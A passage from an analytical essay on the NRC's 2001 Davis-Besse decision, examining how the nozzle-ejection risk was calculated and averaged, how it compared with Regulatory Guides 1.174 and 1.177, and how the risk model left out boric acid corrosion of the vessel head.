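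- Which inputs came from the party that wants to keep operating, and does any estimate avoid them?
- Could another analyst reproduce every adjustment, including the last one, from the written record?
- What range does the analyst give, and is it wide enough to include the results of other reasonable assumptions?

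## Converting a failure rate into a risk for the weeks in question

The NRC adjusted FirstEnergy's model and settled on an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻² nozzle ejections per reactor-year at Davis-Besse. To get the risk of core damage for the seven weeks after 31 December, it multiplied this rate by the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) and then by the length of the period. In 2004 the NRC and GAO were still arguing about which of the results to compare with the NRC's guideline.

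### From an ejected nozzle to a damaged core

FirstEnergy used a CCDP of 2.7 × 10⁻³, meaning that about one ejection in 370 would lead to core damage. The NRC adopted this figure, which it could check against a risk model of Davis-Besse that the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory had built for the agency. That model gave 2.5 × 10⁻³ for a medium-sized break in the coolant system.

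The two values agree closely, as GAO's consultants noted, but both analyses treat an ejected nozzle as an ordinary medium-sized break, even though an ejection also removes a control rod. The NRC concluded that boiling in the core and the boric acid in the emergency water would still keep the nuclear reaction shut down. The consultants pointed out that nobody had analysed an ejection at full pressure but almost no power, when the rods sit deep in the core and losing one adds more to the reaction. A plant is in that state only briefly, so the omission probably matters little for seven weeks of normal running.

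The human part of the estimate matters more. After a break, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, operators have to realign the pumps to recirculate the water that has collected in the containment building. Failures at this stage account for almost all of the laboratory's 2.5 × 10⁻³, including a 1 × 10⁻³ probability that the operators make a mistake. That probability came from a human factors analysis, and testing the pumps cannot confirm it.

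If the operators' error simply adds to the other causes of failure, it accounts for 40 per cent of the CCDP. Raising the error probability to 1 in 100 would raise the CCDP to

2.5 × 10⁻³ − 1 × 10⁻³ + 1 × 10⁻² = 1.15 × 10⁻²,

and every risk figure calculated from it would be 4.6 times as high. Eliminating the error altogether would lower the CCDP only to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The extra operator whom FirstEnergy promised could therefore reduce the risk somewhat, although GAO's interviews raised doubts about whether the NRC's staff understood how much such measures would change the CCDP.

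### The yearly rate and the seven-week probability

Multiplying the ejection frequency by FirstEnergy's CCDP gives the increase in core damage frequency (CDF) from the suspected cracks:

2.0 × 10⁻² × 2.7 × 10⁻³ = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one in 18,500 per year.

In the laboratory's model, medium-sized breaks from ordinary causes contributed only 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The mean estimate for all accidents that start inside the plant was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the cracks alone roughly doubled that total. The consultants thought even this simple comparison should have shown the staff that the increase was significant.

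The period from 31 December 2001 to 16 February 2002 is 47 days, or 0.13 years. The incremental core damage probability, meaning the added chance of core damage over that period, is therefore

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year × 0.13 years = 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 140,000.

The NRC rounded this to 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000. The consultants noted that this amounts to treating seven weeks as a tenth of a year. The rounding reduced the estimated risk by almost 30 per cent, though it did not decide the outcome.

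The two results are in different units. A frequency is the rate at which risk builds up, and a probability is the amount that has built up by the end of a stated period. FirstEnergy's lower ejection frequency gives an increase in CDF of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ *per year*. The NRC's unrounded result has the same digits but is for *seven weeks*. Over those seven weeks, FirstEnergy's model gives about 9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly an eighth of the NRC's figure, so a reader who overlooked the units could wrongly conclude that the company and the regulator agreed.

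### Which number to compare with the guideline

The NRC judged the increase against its guideline for licence changes, under which it would not normally approve a rise in CDF of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year or more. GAO concluded that the estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year was more than five times this limit.

In its reply, the NRC called that figure "an intermediate step in our calculation". The figure represented the risk of running for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. The agency averaged the increase over a year, counting 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the seven weeks and zero for the rest, and gave the result as about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which was below the limit. It argued that leaving out the averaging would make seven weeks of operation look as risky as a year.

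GAO's comparison is sound only if the limit applies to the rate at any moment, however briefly it lasts. A plant that ran at the higher rate for one hour would then exceed the limit, although the added probability of core damage would be about one in 160 million. A permanent change that added 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year could meet the limit, even though it would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ over twenty years. The seven weeks at Davis-Besse added less risk than one year of that permanent change, so the NRC's argument about duration had some merit.

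A weakness of the NRC's average is that it depends on which year the analyst picks. The increase after 16 February could plausibly be zero if the inspection leads to the repair of every dangerous crack. But the twelve months *ending* on 16 February include the same seven weeks and no period after a repair. If the plant was in the same condition throughout those months, their average is the full 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

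Averaging over a longer period would make the figure even smaller. Over ten years, the NRC's unrounded result becomes 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, although the plant's total risk is the same. GAO's consultants compared the method to excusing a motorist who drives at 100 miles an hour for a tenth of the time because his average speed, counting the hours the car is in the garage, is only 10. The comparison is apt if the NRC's guideline, like a speed limit, applies at every moment, but it doesn't settle whether that is so. NRC officials explained the guideline differently at different times.

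In December 2003 Richard Barrett, an NRC official, told the consultants that the guideline should be applied to the probability, although its text refers to frequency. In February 2004 the agency said the frequency was meant to be an annual average. GAO found no earlier record of the NRC describing 5 × 10⁻⁶ as a frequency; the agency's written evaluation of December 2002 had called it a probability. But in February 2003, a year before the agency's explanation, Long had already described and criticised the idea of counting only the seven weeks.

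Averaging over exactly one year also hides the change of units, because the number stays the same when a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ becomes a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The consultants thought the average unnecessary, since a probability already accounts for a period shorter than a year. It is better to report that probability and compare it with a limit written for temporary conditions.

### Why the clock started on 31 December

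Long's objection holds even if the NRC was right to average. The seven-week calculation counts the risk from cracking only from 1 January, but the plant had been running with the same suspected cracks since before the NRC's bulletin of 3 August. Long argued that when the agency chose the December deadline, it should logically have asked whether the risk that would build up before that date met the guideline.

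He did not work out the figures, but the NRC's rate makes this simple. For the 150 days from the bulletin to 31 December:

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 150/365 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

For all 197 days from the bulletin to 16 February:

5.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 197/365 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Averaged over one year, both are above 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The analysis could not justify waiting until December, so Long thought using it to justify waiting another 47 days was illogical.

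Managers meeting in late November could do nothing about risk the plant had already run, so there is good reason to leave those months out when comparing future options. But the 80 days from the decision meeting of 28 November to 16 February alone give a risk of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, slightly over the limit.

A defender of the NRC could answer that the decision added only 47 days of operation, because the alternative was a shutdown on 31 December. The figure of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ is right for comparing the two shutdown dates. It measures the risk added by the delay, which the managers could weigh against the benefits of waiting. It does not show that the total risk from running with suspected cracks was acceptable, because it leaves out most of the time the plant ran with them.

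The result also depends on an arbitrary deadline. Brian Sheron, the associate director who called for the two votes, told GAO's consultants that the deadline could just as easily have been 28 February. The same calculation would then have given no added risk from running until 16 February, even though the cracks and the shutdown date would have been the same.

All these figures assume a constant failure rate. Cracks tend to grow, so each week was probably more dangerous than the last. In that case, the final 47 of the 197 days carried more than their proportional share of the risk, which would be about a quarter.

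### How short extensions add up

At a given rate, a shorter period gives a smaller probability. At 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the NRC's averaged increase stays below the threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year for any period up to about 67 days. FirstEnergy originally wanted to run until the end of March, 90 days past the deadline, which would have exceeded the threshold, but the compromise date met it.

Suppose FirstEnergy had returned in February and asked to run for the remaining 43 days. If the NRC had restarted the clock, the second request would have passed too:

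| Period counted | Days | Added probability of core damage | Below 1 × 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 16 February | 47 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 16 February to 31 March | 43 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 31 December to 31 March | 90 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

Two approvals would have allowed what the method ruled out as a single request. Eight consecutive 45-day extensions, each adding 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability, would have kept the plant running for almost a year with a total added probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC never considered a full year of operation, but the calculation would not have prevented the agency from approving one in steps.

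Even a far more dangerous plant could pass if its operator asked for a short enough period. With an increase in CDF of 1 × 10⁻² per year, nearly 200 times the Davis-Besse estimate, an operator could still justify running for almost nine hours, and could then use the same calculation to justify another period of the same length.

The remedy is to keep one running total of risk for each known problem. The total covers the period from when the operator or regulator first has good reason to suspect the damage until an inspection rules it out or a repair removes it. Each request for more time must add the new risk to the risk already run, and the regulator compares the sum with a limit it set before the first request. If analysts revise the rate, they recalculate the risk for the whole period. A separate cap on the rate prevents an operator from justifying a very dangerous condition by keeping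 it brief.

The NRC already expects operators to track the cumulative effect of successive licence changes. It has also written a procedure for newly discovered safety problems, partly in response to GAO's criticism. *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (NRC, 2020) tells staff that their options may differ in how long a plant has before it must comply fully with the regulations. It also warns them against favouring the status quo and against making choices that justify earlier mistakes.

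With a running total, the NRC would have seen FirstEnergy's November 2001 offer as a proposal to lengthen the wait from 150 days to 197 and raise the added probability of core damage from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC could still have accepted the offer, but would have had to explain why a total above its guideline was tolerable.

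## Comparing the result with guidelines for small risk increases

The limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year that the NRC and GAO argued over comes from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998 for operators who choose to support a licence change request with a risk assessment. The NRC had no acceptance guideline for a plant that was probably already damaged, so its staff used this one in the autumn of 2001.

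### Where the limits come from

The limits are based on the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than about 0.1 per cent to the other risks the public faces. Checking a plant against those goals directly would require modelling how radioactive material spreads and whom it harms, so the NRC uses two substitutes. Core damage frequency (CDF) is used in place of the risk of dying later from cancer. Large early release frequency, the rate of accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take shelter or leave, is used in place of the risk of dying soon after an accident.

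In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using PRA more widely alongside its traditional engineering rules, as far as the methods and data allowed. It hoped to remove unnecessary conservatism from those rules, but operators still had to comply with each rule until the agency changed it.

The current edition of the guide, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains why the limits are strict. The agency could in theory have let operators raise risk until their plants barely provided adequate protection, the legal minimum. It allows only small increases because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. A plant can therefore exceed the limits and still provide adequate protection.

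### Three regions for a risk increase

The guide sorts a proposed change by how much it would raise each of the two frequencies, using the boundaries that applied in 2001.

| Region | Increase in CDF, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total |
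| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC may therefore consider an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year at a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ but not at one with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Even in Region III, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce the plant's total CDF if there are signs that it is well above 10⁻⁴, such as a history at the plant that points to a safety concern.

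The NRC calls the boundaries approximate and deliberately "blurry", and it examines a request more closely the nearer the result is to a boundary. Operators who approve their own changes under an NRC programme must treat the limits as strict and seek the agency's approval if they exceed one.

For Davis-Besse, GAO gives a baseline CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Adding the NRC's estimate for the cracks, 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, gives a total of 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ while the plant was running. The NRC's averaged figure of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ is still in Region II, where acceptability also depends on the total CDF. Adding that figure to the higher baseline gives 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, which looks acceptable, but the baseline excludes external events such as earthquakes, which the total should include under the guidelines.

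### The five principles and the September assessment

A small increase in risk is only one of five conditions in the guide. The NRC expects a proposed change to:

- meet current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption;
- be consistent with defence in depth;
- keep sufficient safety margins;
- raise risk only slightly, if at all, in keeping with the safety goals;
- come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

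The staff needed an intermediate step to apply these conditions to a plant that had not asked to change anything. The NRC normally presumes that a plant complying with the regulations is safe enough. Guidance from January 2001 let the staff set that presumption aside in a "special circumstance", such as new evidence that a known hazard was much more likely than they had thought. The inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation over the vessel head, so an operator could follow them and still miss a leaking nozzle. The staff decided that this was a special circumstance and applied the five principles.

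In mid-September 2001 the NRC staff judged that Davis-Besse met the first principle and failed the other four. According to GAO, three of the failures arose because the required inspections could miss cracked nozzles, so the NRC could not be sure that the plant had enough defence in depth, enough safety margin or any real monitoring of the nozzles. The plant failed the principle on risk because the risk estimate was close to an unacceptable level and highly uncertain. Later that autumn the staff concluded that the plant was probably breaking the regulations as well.

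FirstEnergy's late-November offer does not seem to have changed this assessment much. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical 2002 report by NIRS, reproduces a slide from the staff's briefing of 30 November, the day after the office director accepted the February date. The staff thought it likely that one of the plant's three barriers was degraded and that its safety margins were reduced. They noted that there would be no monitoring until the inspection. They put the increase in CDF at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, before crediting FirstEnergy's temporary measures.

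The report concludes that the plant met none of the five principles. This goes a little further than the slide, since a reduced margin may still be sufficient, and the staff also noted that Davis-Besse had a large containment building. But the range for CDF is hard to reconcile with a small increase. It runs from the bottom of Region II to thirteen times that region's upper limit, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, already in Region I. The guide's limits apply to the mean of the estimate, which is higher than the midpoint if the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale.

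In a status report written the same day, the staff acknowledged that the risk could be above the "normally accepted guidelines" but found no undue risk to the public. So when the NRC made its decision, its staff were not claiming that Davis-Besse clearly met the guidelines. GAO could find no record of an analysis showing how FirstEnergy's offer satisfied the principles. The guide did not explain how to apply the principles, whether one outranked another, or what to do if a plant failed some of them.

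### Davis-Besse against each guideline

Several other guidelines were available in 2001. Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers requests to relax technical specifications, for example to let a plant run longer with a safety pump out of service. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had guidance on the risk of maintenance, and EPRI had published its own. The table compares the NRC's and FirstEnergy's estimates, without credit for the temporary measures, with each of these guidelines.

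| Guideline | Written for | Upper limit | NRC's estimate | FirstEnergy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.174, CDF | Licence changes | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ (5.4 times the limit) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ (below) |
| The same, averaged over a year | Licence changes | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, which the NRC rounded to 5 × 10⁻⁶ (below) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ (below) |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174, large early releases | Licence changes | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 8 × 10⁻⁸ (below) | 1 × 10⁻⁸ (below) |
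| Regulatory Guide 1.177 | Relaxed technical specifications | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the period | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ (14 times the limit) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ (1.8 times the limit) |
| Nuclear Energy Institute | Maintenance | – | Acceptable only with further action to evaluate or manage the risk, according to GAO | – |
| EPRI | Operators' use of risk assessments | – | The same, according to GAO | – |

The figures for large early releases use a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³ from the staff's slide. I take this to be the chance of such a release once the core is damaged.

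The containment building keeps them low. The NRC applies both sets of limits, so a plant that passes this one must still meet the limit on core damage.

Regulatory Guide 1.177 is the closest match because its limit, like the risk of running for seven more weeks, is a probability for a temporary condition. Even FirstEnergy's own estimate exceeded the limit. The plant would have reached it in a little over three days at the NRC's rate and in 26 days at FirstEnergy's. The match is imperfect because an operator can use a relaxed specification repeatedly, which may be one reason the limit is so low, whereas the delay at Davis-Besse would happen once.

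The industry guidance on maintenance also covers temporary conditions. Under GAO's reading, FirstEnergy could have met this guidance if its temporary measures counted as managing the risk.

The comparison with Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the weakest, although both sides relied on it. In February 2003, NRC chairman Meserve told a public meeting that the guide was for permanent licence changes and did not literally apply to a few weeks of extra operation. NIRS's *Regarding Commission Comments On The Abandonment Of The Agency's Risk-Informed Safety Decision* (2003) replied that the NRC's draft shutdown order had relied on the guide's five principles. The order had called the process "appropriate for other regulatory decisionmaking purposes" because it addressed whether the public was adequately protected.

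If Meserve was right, the NRC's averaged result proves little, and GAO's finding of a fivefold excess is also much less convincing. The comparison with Regulatory Guide 1.177 does not have this problem.

### What the guidelines are good for

The case for acceptance guidelines is strongest when an operator wants relief from a rule that does little for safety. In *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Licensing Reviews* (2020), the NRC tells its staff that using risk information makes similar decisions more consistent and keeps attention on the most important problems. Without a shared scale, a reviewer may spend as long on a trivial departure from the rules as on a dangerous one.

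*Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* (Zoulis, 2022) describes a good example. NRC rules required a backup system to start the emergency water supply to the steam generators if the reactor failed to shut down when it should. One operator's system was unreliable, obsolete and no longer supported by its supplier. The NRC estimated the frequency of each of the two relevant accident sequences at around 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, about half a million times lower than the estimate for the cracks at Davis-Besse. The operator applied for an exemption in January 2022, and the NRC granted it in March.

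Here the operator knew which equipment it wanted to retire and what that equipment did, so analysts could model the plant with and without it. Even if they had underestimated the risk increase by a factor of 1,000, the actual increase would still have been in Region III.

### Why damage is different

Nobody knew what had changed at Davis-Besse, so the analysts had to estimate the condition of the metal as well as its consequences, and a factor of 1,000 would have greatly changed the result. Under the guide, operators should show that a change would generally stay in the same region under other reasonable assumptions. The staff's range for Davis-Besse crossed the boundary between Regions I and II.

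An operator can also withdraw a request for a licence change if the risk turns out to be too high, and the plant is no worse off. Damage has already raised the risk, so the useful question is how soon to end the increase. A limit on voluntary increases was not designed for deciding this.

The NRC also used the guide's number without applying all of its conditions. Under the guide, the operator has the burden of justifying its methods and data. The guide also calls for benefits in proportion to the added risk, and for monitoring that would catch deterioration long before it threatened the public. In November 2001, the NRC's managers thought the agency had the burden of proof, and the nozzles could not be monitored until the plant shut down.

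However, if the NRC keeps plants well above the legal minimum partly because new problems keep emerging, some of that margin is there to absorb problems like the cracks. A regulator could then reasonably tolerate more risk from a newly discovered fault than from a change the operator requests for its own convenience. NRC officials told GAO something similar, saying that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants. They added that the agency uses the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year.

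The argument about margin is a good reason not to shut a plant automatically when it exceeds a limit. But the NRC needed a sound estimate of the cracks' risk to tell how much of the margin they had used. The 1,500 decisions are less persuasive, because experience with ordinary licence requests does not show that the process works for hidden damage.

A regulator can still use the guidelines for damage if it treats high and low results differently. A result above the limit is a good reason to act, unless the analyst can show the inputs were too pessimistic. A result below the limit is a weaker reason not to act, because any kind of failure the analyst left out would add to the risk. According to Long, NRC managers did roughly the reverse.

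### The guidelines today

The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of its regulatory guides last updated in August 2024, shows three revisions of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the latest from January 2018, and two of Regulatory Guide 1.177, the latest from January 2021. The 5 × 10⁻⁷ limit in the table is the one GAO cited in 2004, so anyone assessing a new case should check the 2021 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.177.

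The 2018 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174 keeps the three regions and the five principles. It also requires an operator to justify any new or longer temporary condition that a licence change would allow, and to show that the condition is consistent with defence in depth. When a result approaches or slightly exceeds a limit, the operator should report the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's CDF.

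Operators may combine several changes in one request, so that reductions in risk offset increases. But they should not trade a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

Since January 2021, operators have also been able to use the Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations, the streamlined route behind the 2022 exemption. It lets them defer or drop compliance with a requirement when the effect on safety is minimal. To qualify, an operator must have a PRA that meets the NRC's standards, have an expert panel review the issue, and track the cumulative effect of its requests. At first few plants qualified, and the NRC excluded changes to technical specifications because its staff assumed that everything in them was important. The NRC relaxed the entry requirements in June 2021 and dropped the exclusion in 2022.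 An increase like the one at Davis-Besse would be far too large for this route.

Even with a risk this small, the staff had trouble deciding how much defence in depth to require. The 2018 edition lists seven considerations for judging it but, as Zoulis points out, leaves technical staff to judge whether a change has a "significant impact" on them, without defining the term. In 2004, GAO had made much the same complaint about the five principles.

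Larger changes may follow from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and pressed it to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety.

So far, the clearest change to the use of risk estimates concerns new reactors. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA is central to these rules and that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) describes acceptable ways to develop these measures and targets, and the agency took comments on it until 21 September. In August the agency also published its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would supplement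 its existing advice on reviewing risk assessments.

A proposal that the NRC issued on 1 July 2026 could affect existing plants. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that it covers how plants are built, modified and operated, and includes risk-based alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners should have a final version to review around the end of the year or early in 2027. Until then, the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 remain the natural starting point, but an operator or reviewer should check for a newer edition of the guide before relying on them.

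The NRC has made less progress on guidance for the kind of calculation that Davis-Besse depended on. In June 2026 it abandoned a draft guide on how operators should present probabilistic fracture mechanics, which estimates how likely cracks are to cause a failure, because the draft was not clear enough. Reviewers will have to rely on their own expertise, and the agency has been losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

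## Looking for what the risk model leaves out

The estimates that the NRC and FirstEnergy compared with the guidelines covered only nozzle ejection caused by a circumferential crack. The cavity that workers found in March 2002 came from an axial crack and corrosion. Neither calculation included these causes, so better inputs would not have revealed the danger.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The NRC published *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* in 2009, more than seven years after the decision, and revised it in 2017. In the revised edition, the NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from a lack of knowledge: parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

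Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the inputs, such as the 1.1 leaks a year or the 5 per cent chance that an inspector misses one. An analyst can give each input a range, run a Monte Carlo simulation and report the spread of the results as error bars. The error bars show how far the answer could move if the inputs are wrong, but only if the model itself is right.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations and assumptions describe the process correctly. For example, FirstEnergy and William Shack gave different accounts of how cracks grow. Error bars can include this doubt if the analyst runs several models, but they cover only the alternatives that somebody has built.

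Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the model includes every way the system can fail. Error bars cannot capture it, because a failure missing from the model has no input to vary. Analysts can later add a failure they knowingly left out, or work out how bad it could be, but they can't do either for one nobody has thought of. The NRC's advice for dealing with this uncertainty includes monitoring the plant, feeding the results back into the analysis and correcting problems as they appear. That advice would have been hard to follow at Davis-Besse, because nobody could monitor the nozzles until the reactor shut down.

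Engineers already knew that the vessel head could corrode. The NRC's staff left this out of the risk model because they believed escaping coolant would dry too fast to do harm.

### How the acid stayed wet

The staff had seen white, fluffy deposits on plant equipment, which seemed to confirm that leaking coolant dried harmlessly. GAO's consultants replied that evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid. This liquid evaporates more slowly and corrodes steel much faster, so wet acid can sit against the metal under a dry crust.

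The shape of a cracked nozzle makes this more likely. The staff were picturing leaking flanges dripping onto an open, hot surface. Coolant from a cracked nozzle must travel six to eight inches through a narrow crevice before it reaches the top of the head, which gives the acid far more opportunity to concentrate.

This is also why ignoring axial cracks was a mistake. They hardly mattered to the accident the analysts were modelling, but the consultants believed these cracks were the main source of the leakage that caused the cavity.

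### What a fuller model needed

The consultants listed eight things that a model of this damage would have to include:

1. how axial cracks form and grow in the nozzles;
2. how much coolant flows out through them;
3. how the coolant evaporates and the boric acid concentrates;
4. how the acid corrodes the vessel steel;
5. how deep the corrosion has gone at any given time;
6. how the stainless steel lining corrodes and cracks;
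7. how the stress on the weakened vessel changes, and when it ruptures;
8. whether the core is damaged after a rupture.

FirstEnergy's event trees already began with a leaking nozzle, so its analysts could have added a branch for leaks that corrode through the head. Assuming that one leak in 430 caused a rupture this way would have doubled the company's estimate of how often the plant would lose coolant through the head, and assuming one in 55 would have doubled the NRC's estimate.

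Putting a number on that branch would have been hard because the corrosion rate was so uncertain. At the 1987 industry study's rate of four inches a year, acid would get through the six-inch head in 18 months, about one fuel cycle. In one series of tests for that study, carbon steel lost about 0.4 inches a month, which would shorten that to 15 months. Other analyses known to the NRC suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength.

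The consultants accepted that analysts would need to resolve such differences before they could predict the risk accurately. With a fuller model, the NRC would have learned in November 2001 that, at the highest measured rates, a leak could destroy the full thickness of the head between one refuelling shutdown and the next. It would also have learned that nobody had a good estimate of how often this would happen, so it still would not have had a precise answer.

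### The evidence available in 2001

Much of the general evidence was public. In 1987 extensive boric acid corrosion was found at two American plants, Salem 2 and San Onofre 2, and a year later the NRC asked operators to set up programmes to control it. EPRI sponsored tests in which boric acid dripped onto carbon steel. The steel corroded much faster at 600 degrees Fahrenheit, close to Davis-Besse's coolant temperature of 605, than at lower temperatures.

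EPRI published the tests in 1998. An NRC official later explained that the staff had not considered them in their discussions with Davis-Besse because EPRI had never "submitted" the report. EPRI answered that the report was widely available and that the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

French plants had found corrosion from leaking coolant during the 1990s and had introduced procedures to deal with it. France also required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling shutdown. The NRC knew about the French experience. In an internal memo of 15 December 1994, the agency concluded that leakage through a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head, but it decided that cracking was not a short-term safety issue because, according to the analyses, the head would last at least six to nine years.

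The memo is the most damaging item for the NRC because it describes the mechanism that the 2001 estimate left out. It also shows that the agency had a reason for setting corrosion aside, but that reason applied only to a leak that had started recently or corroded slowly. By late 2001, seven years had passed since the memo. An analyst relying on that reason would have needed to know how long any nozzle at Davis-Besse had been leaking.

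There were also signs at the plant itself:

| Sign | What changed | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified coolant leakage | Rose from about 0.06 gallons per minute or less before mid-1998 to between 0.15 and 0.25 after a valve repair in 1999 | Leaks elsewhere in the coolant system |
| Boric acid in the containment air coolers | Workers had seldom cleaned them before 1998, but did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | Leaking flanges and valves |
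| Clogged radiation monitor filters | Normally lasted a month, but clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | Leaking flanges and valves |
| Rust on those filters | Dark iron oxide particles appeared in 1999 | Corrosion of some other steel part |
| Rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head | Photographed during the 2000 refuelling shutdown | Rust carried from elsewhere |

The rise in leakage is weak evidence. It was about four to eight times the leak FirstEnergy later estimated at the nozzle beside the cavity, so most of it probably came from somewhere else. The boric acid in the coolers is not much stronger evidence, because some of the plant's flanges were known to leak.

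Rust is more informative than boric acid, since leaking flanges explain the acid but not the iron, which had to come from corroding carbon steel. That steel could have been somewhere other than the vessel head. In 1999, for example, the NRC had cited FirstEnergy after boric acid corroded several bolts on a valve. The photographs narrowed the possibilities by showing rust-coloured material on the head itself.

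A FirstEnergy employee said he had shown these photographs to one of the NRC's two resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plant. The inspector did not remember seeing them and said he would not have thought the condition significant. NRC inspection reports from 1999 had mentioned the rust on the filters and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel."

The people estimating the risk apparently never heard about any of this from the inspectors. Jack Strosnider, an NRC official involved in the decision, told GAO's consultants that he did not believe anyone had contacted the resident inspector. He thought resident inspectors rarely offered substantive help on such questions.

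A written list of exclusions could have brought the two groups together. For each kind of damage left out of a model, the analyst would have recorded why it was excluded, what observation would undermine that reason, and who would be likely to make that observation. The staff excluded corrosion because leaking acid dries. The analyst would have noted that rust would suggest some of the acid had stayed wet, and that the inspectors and engineers at the plant were the people to ask.

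### The NRC's defence

In May 2004, the NRC responded to GAO's criticism by writing that any risk assessment assumes "complete and accurate information from the licensee" (the plant's operator), which federal regulations require operators to provide. The staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to remove the boric acid from the head during earlier shutdowns. The agency also blamed the corrosion on prolonged leakage combined with old deposits that the company had left on the head.

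The NRC's lessons-learned task force found that FirstEnergy's reply to the bulletin was inconsistent with other information about the plant, and that the NRC might have discovered the damage a few months sooner with accurate information.

It is a weaker defence of the estimate. According to GAO, the NRC thought FirstEnergy's records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections were so poor that it gave the company no credit for them in its calculation. If the records were too poor to show that inspectors would have noticed a leak, they were also poor evidence that the head was clean. The staff doubted the company's information when estimating how often a nozzle would be ejected but relied on it when deciding that corrosion could be ignored.

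The NRC's second argument was that inspectors had found small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion of the head at all six sister Babcock and Wilcox reactors with signs of leaking nozzles. This evidence was relevant and, unlike the corrosion rates, came from real reactors rather than laboratories.

Still, six plants is a small sample. The assumption that gave a seven-in-eight chance of cracks at Davis-Besse also gives a one-in-eight chance that the seventh plant with leaks has some corrosion. That figure is crude, and some corrosion does not mean a hole through the head, but it is too high to justify leaving corrosion out of the model. The comparison also works only if Davis-Besse's head was as clean as the others. The NRC says Davis-Besse differed from the other plants because of caked deposits, so this argument depends on the same doubtful information about cleaning as the first argument.

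Finally, the agency wrote that corrosion so extensive "was not anticipated at the time." In effect, it was objecting to judging the staff with hindsight. Bergendahl makes a similar point in FirstEnergy's own investigation, which describes nozzle cracks as a well-recognised possibility but the damage to the head as unanticipated.

It would be unfair to expect anyone to have predicted a cavity of that size beside nozzle 3. Some of the most striking evidence appeared only after the shutdown, such as the fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid that workers took from the air coolers. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, so the extra seven weeks did not create the problem.

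But the staff could have included corrosion as a possibility without predicting the cavity. The NRC had described the mechanism in 1994, and GAO replied that a model should account for known risks regardless of what an operator reports about its plant. The hindsight defence is more convincing for individual staff members, who may never have seen the memo or the rust, than for the NRC as an organisation.

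### The missing uncertainty analysis

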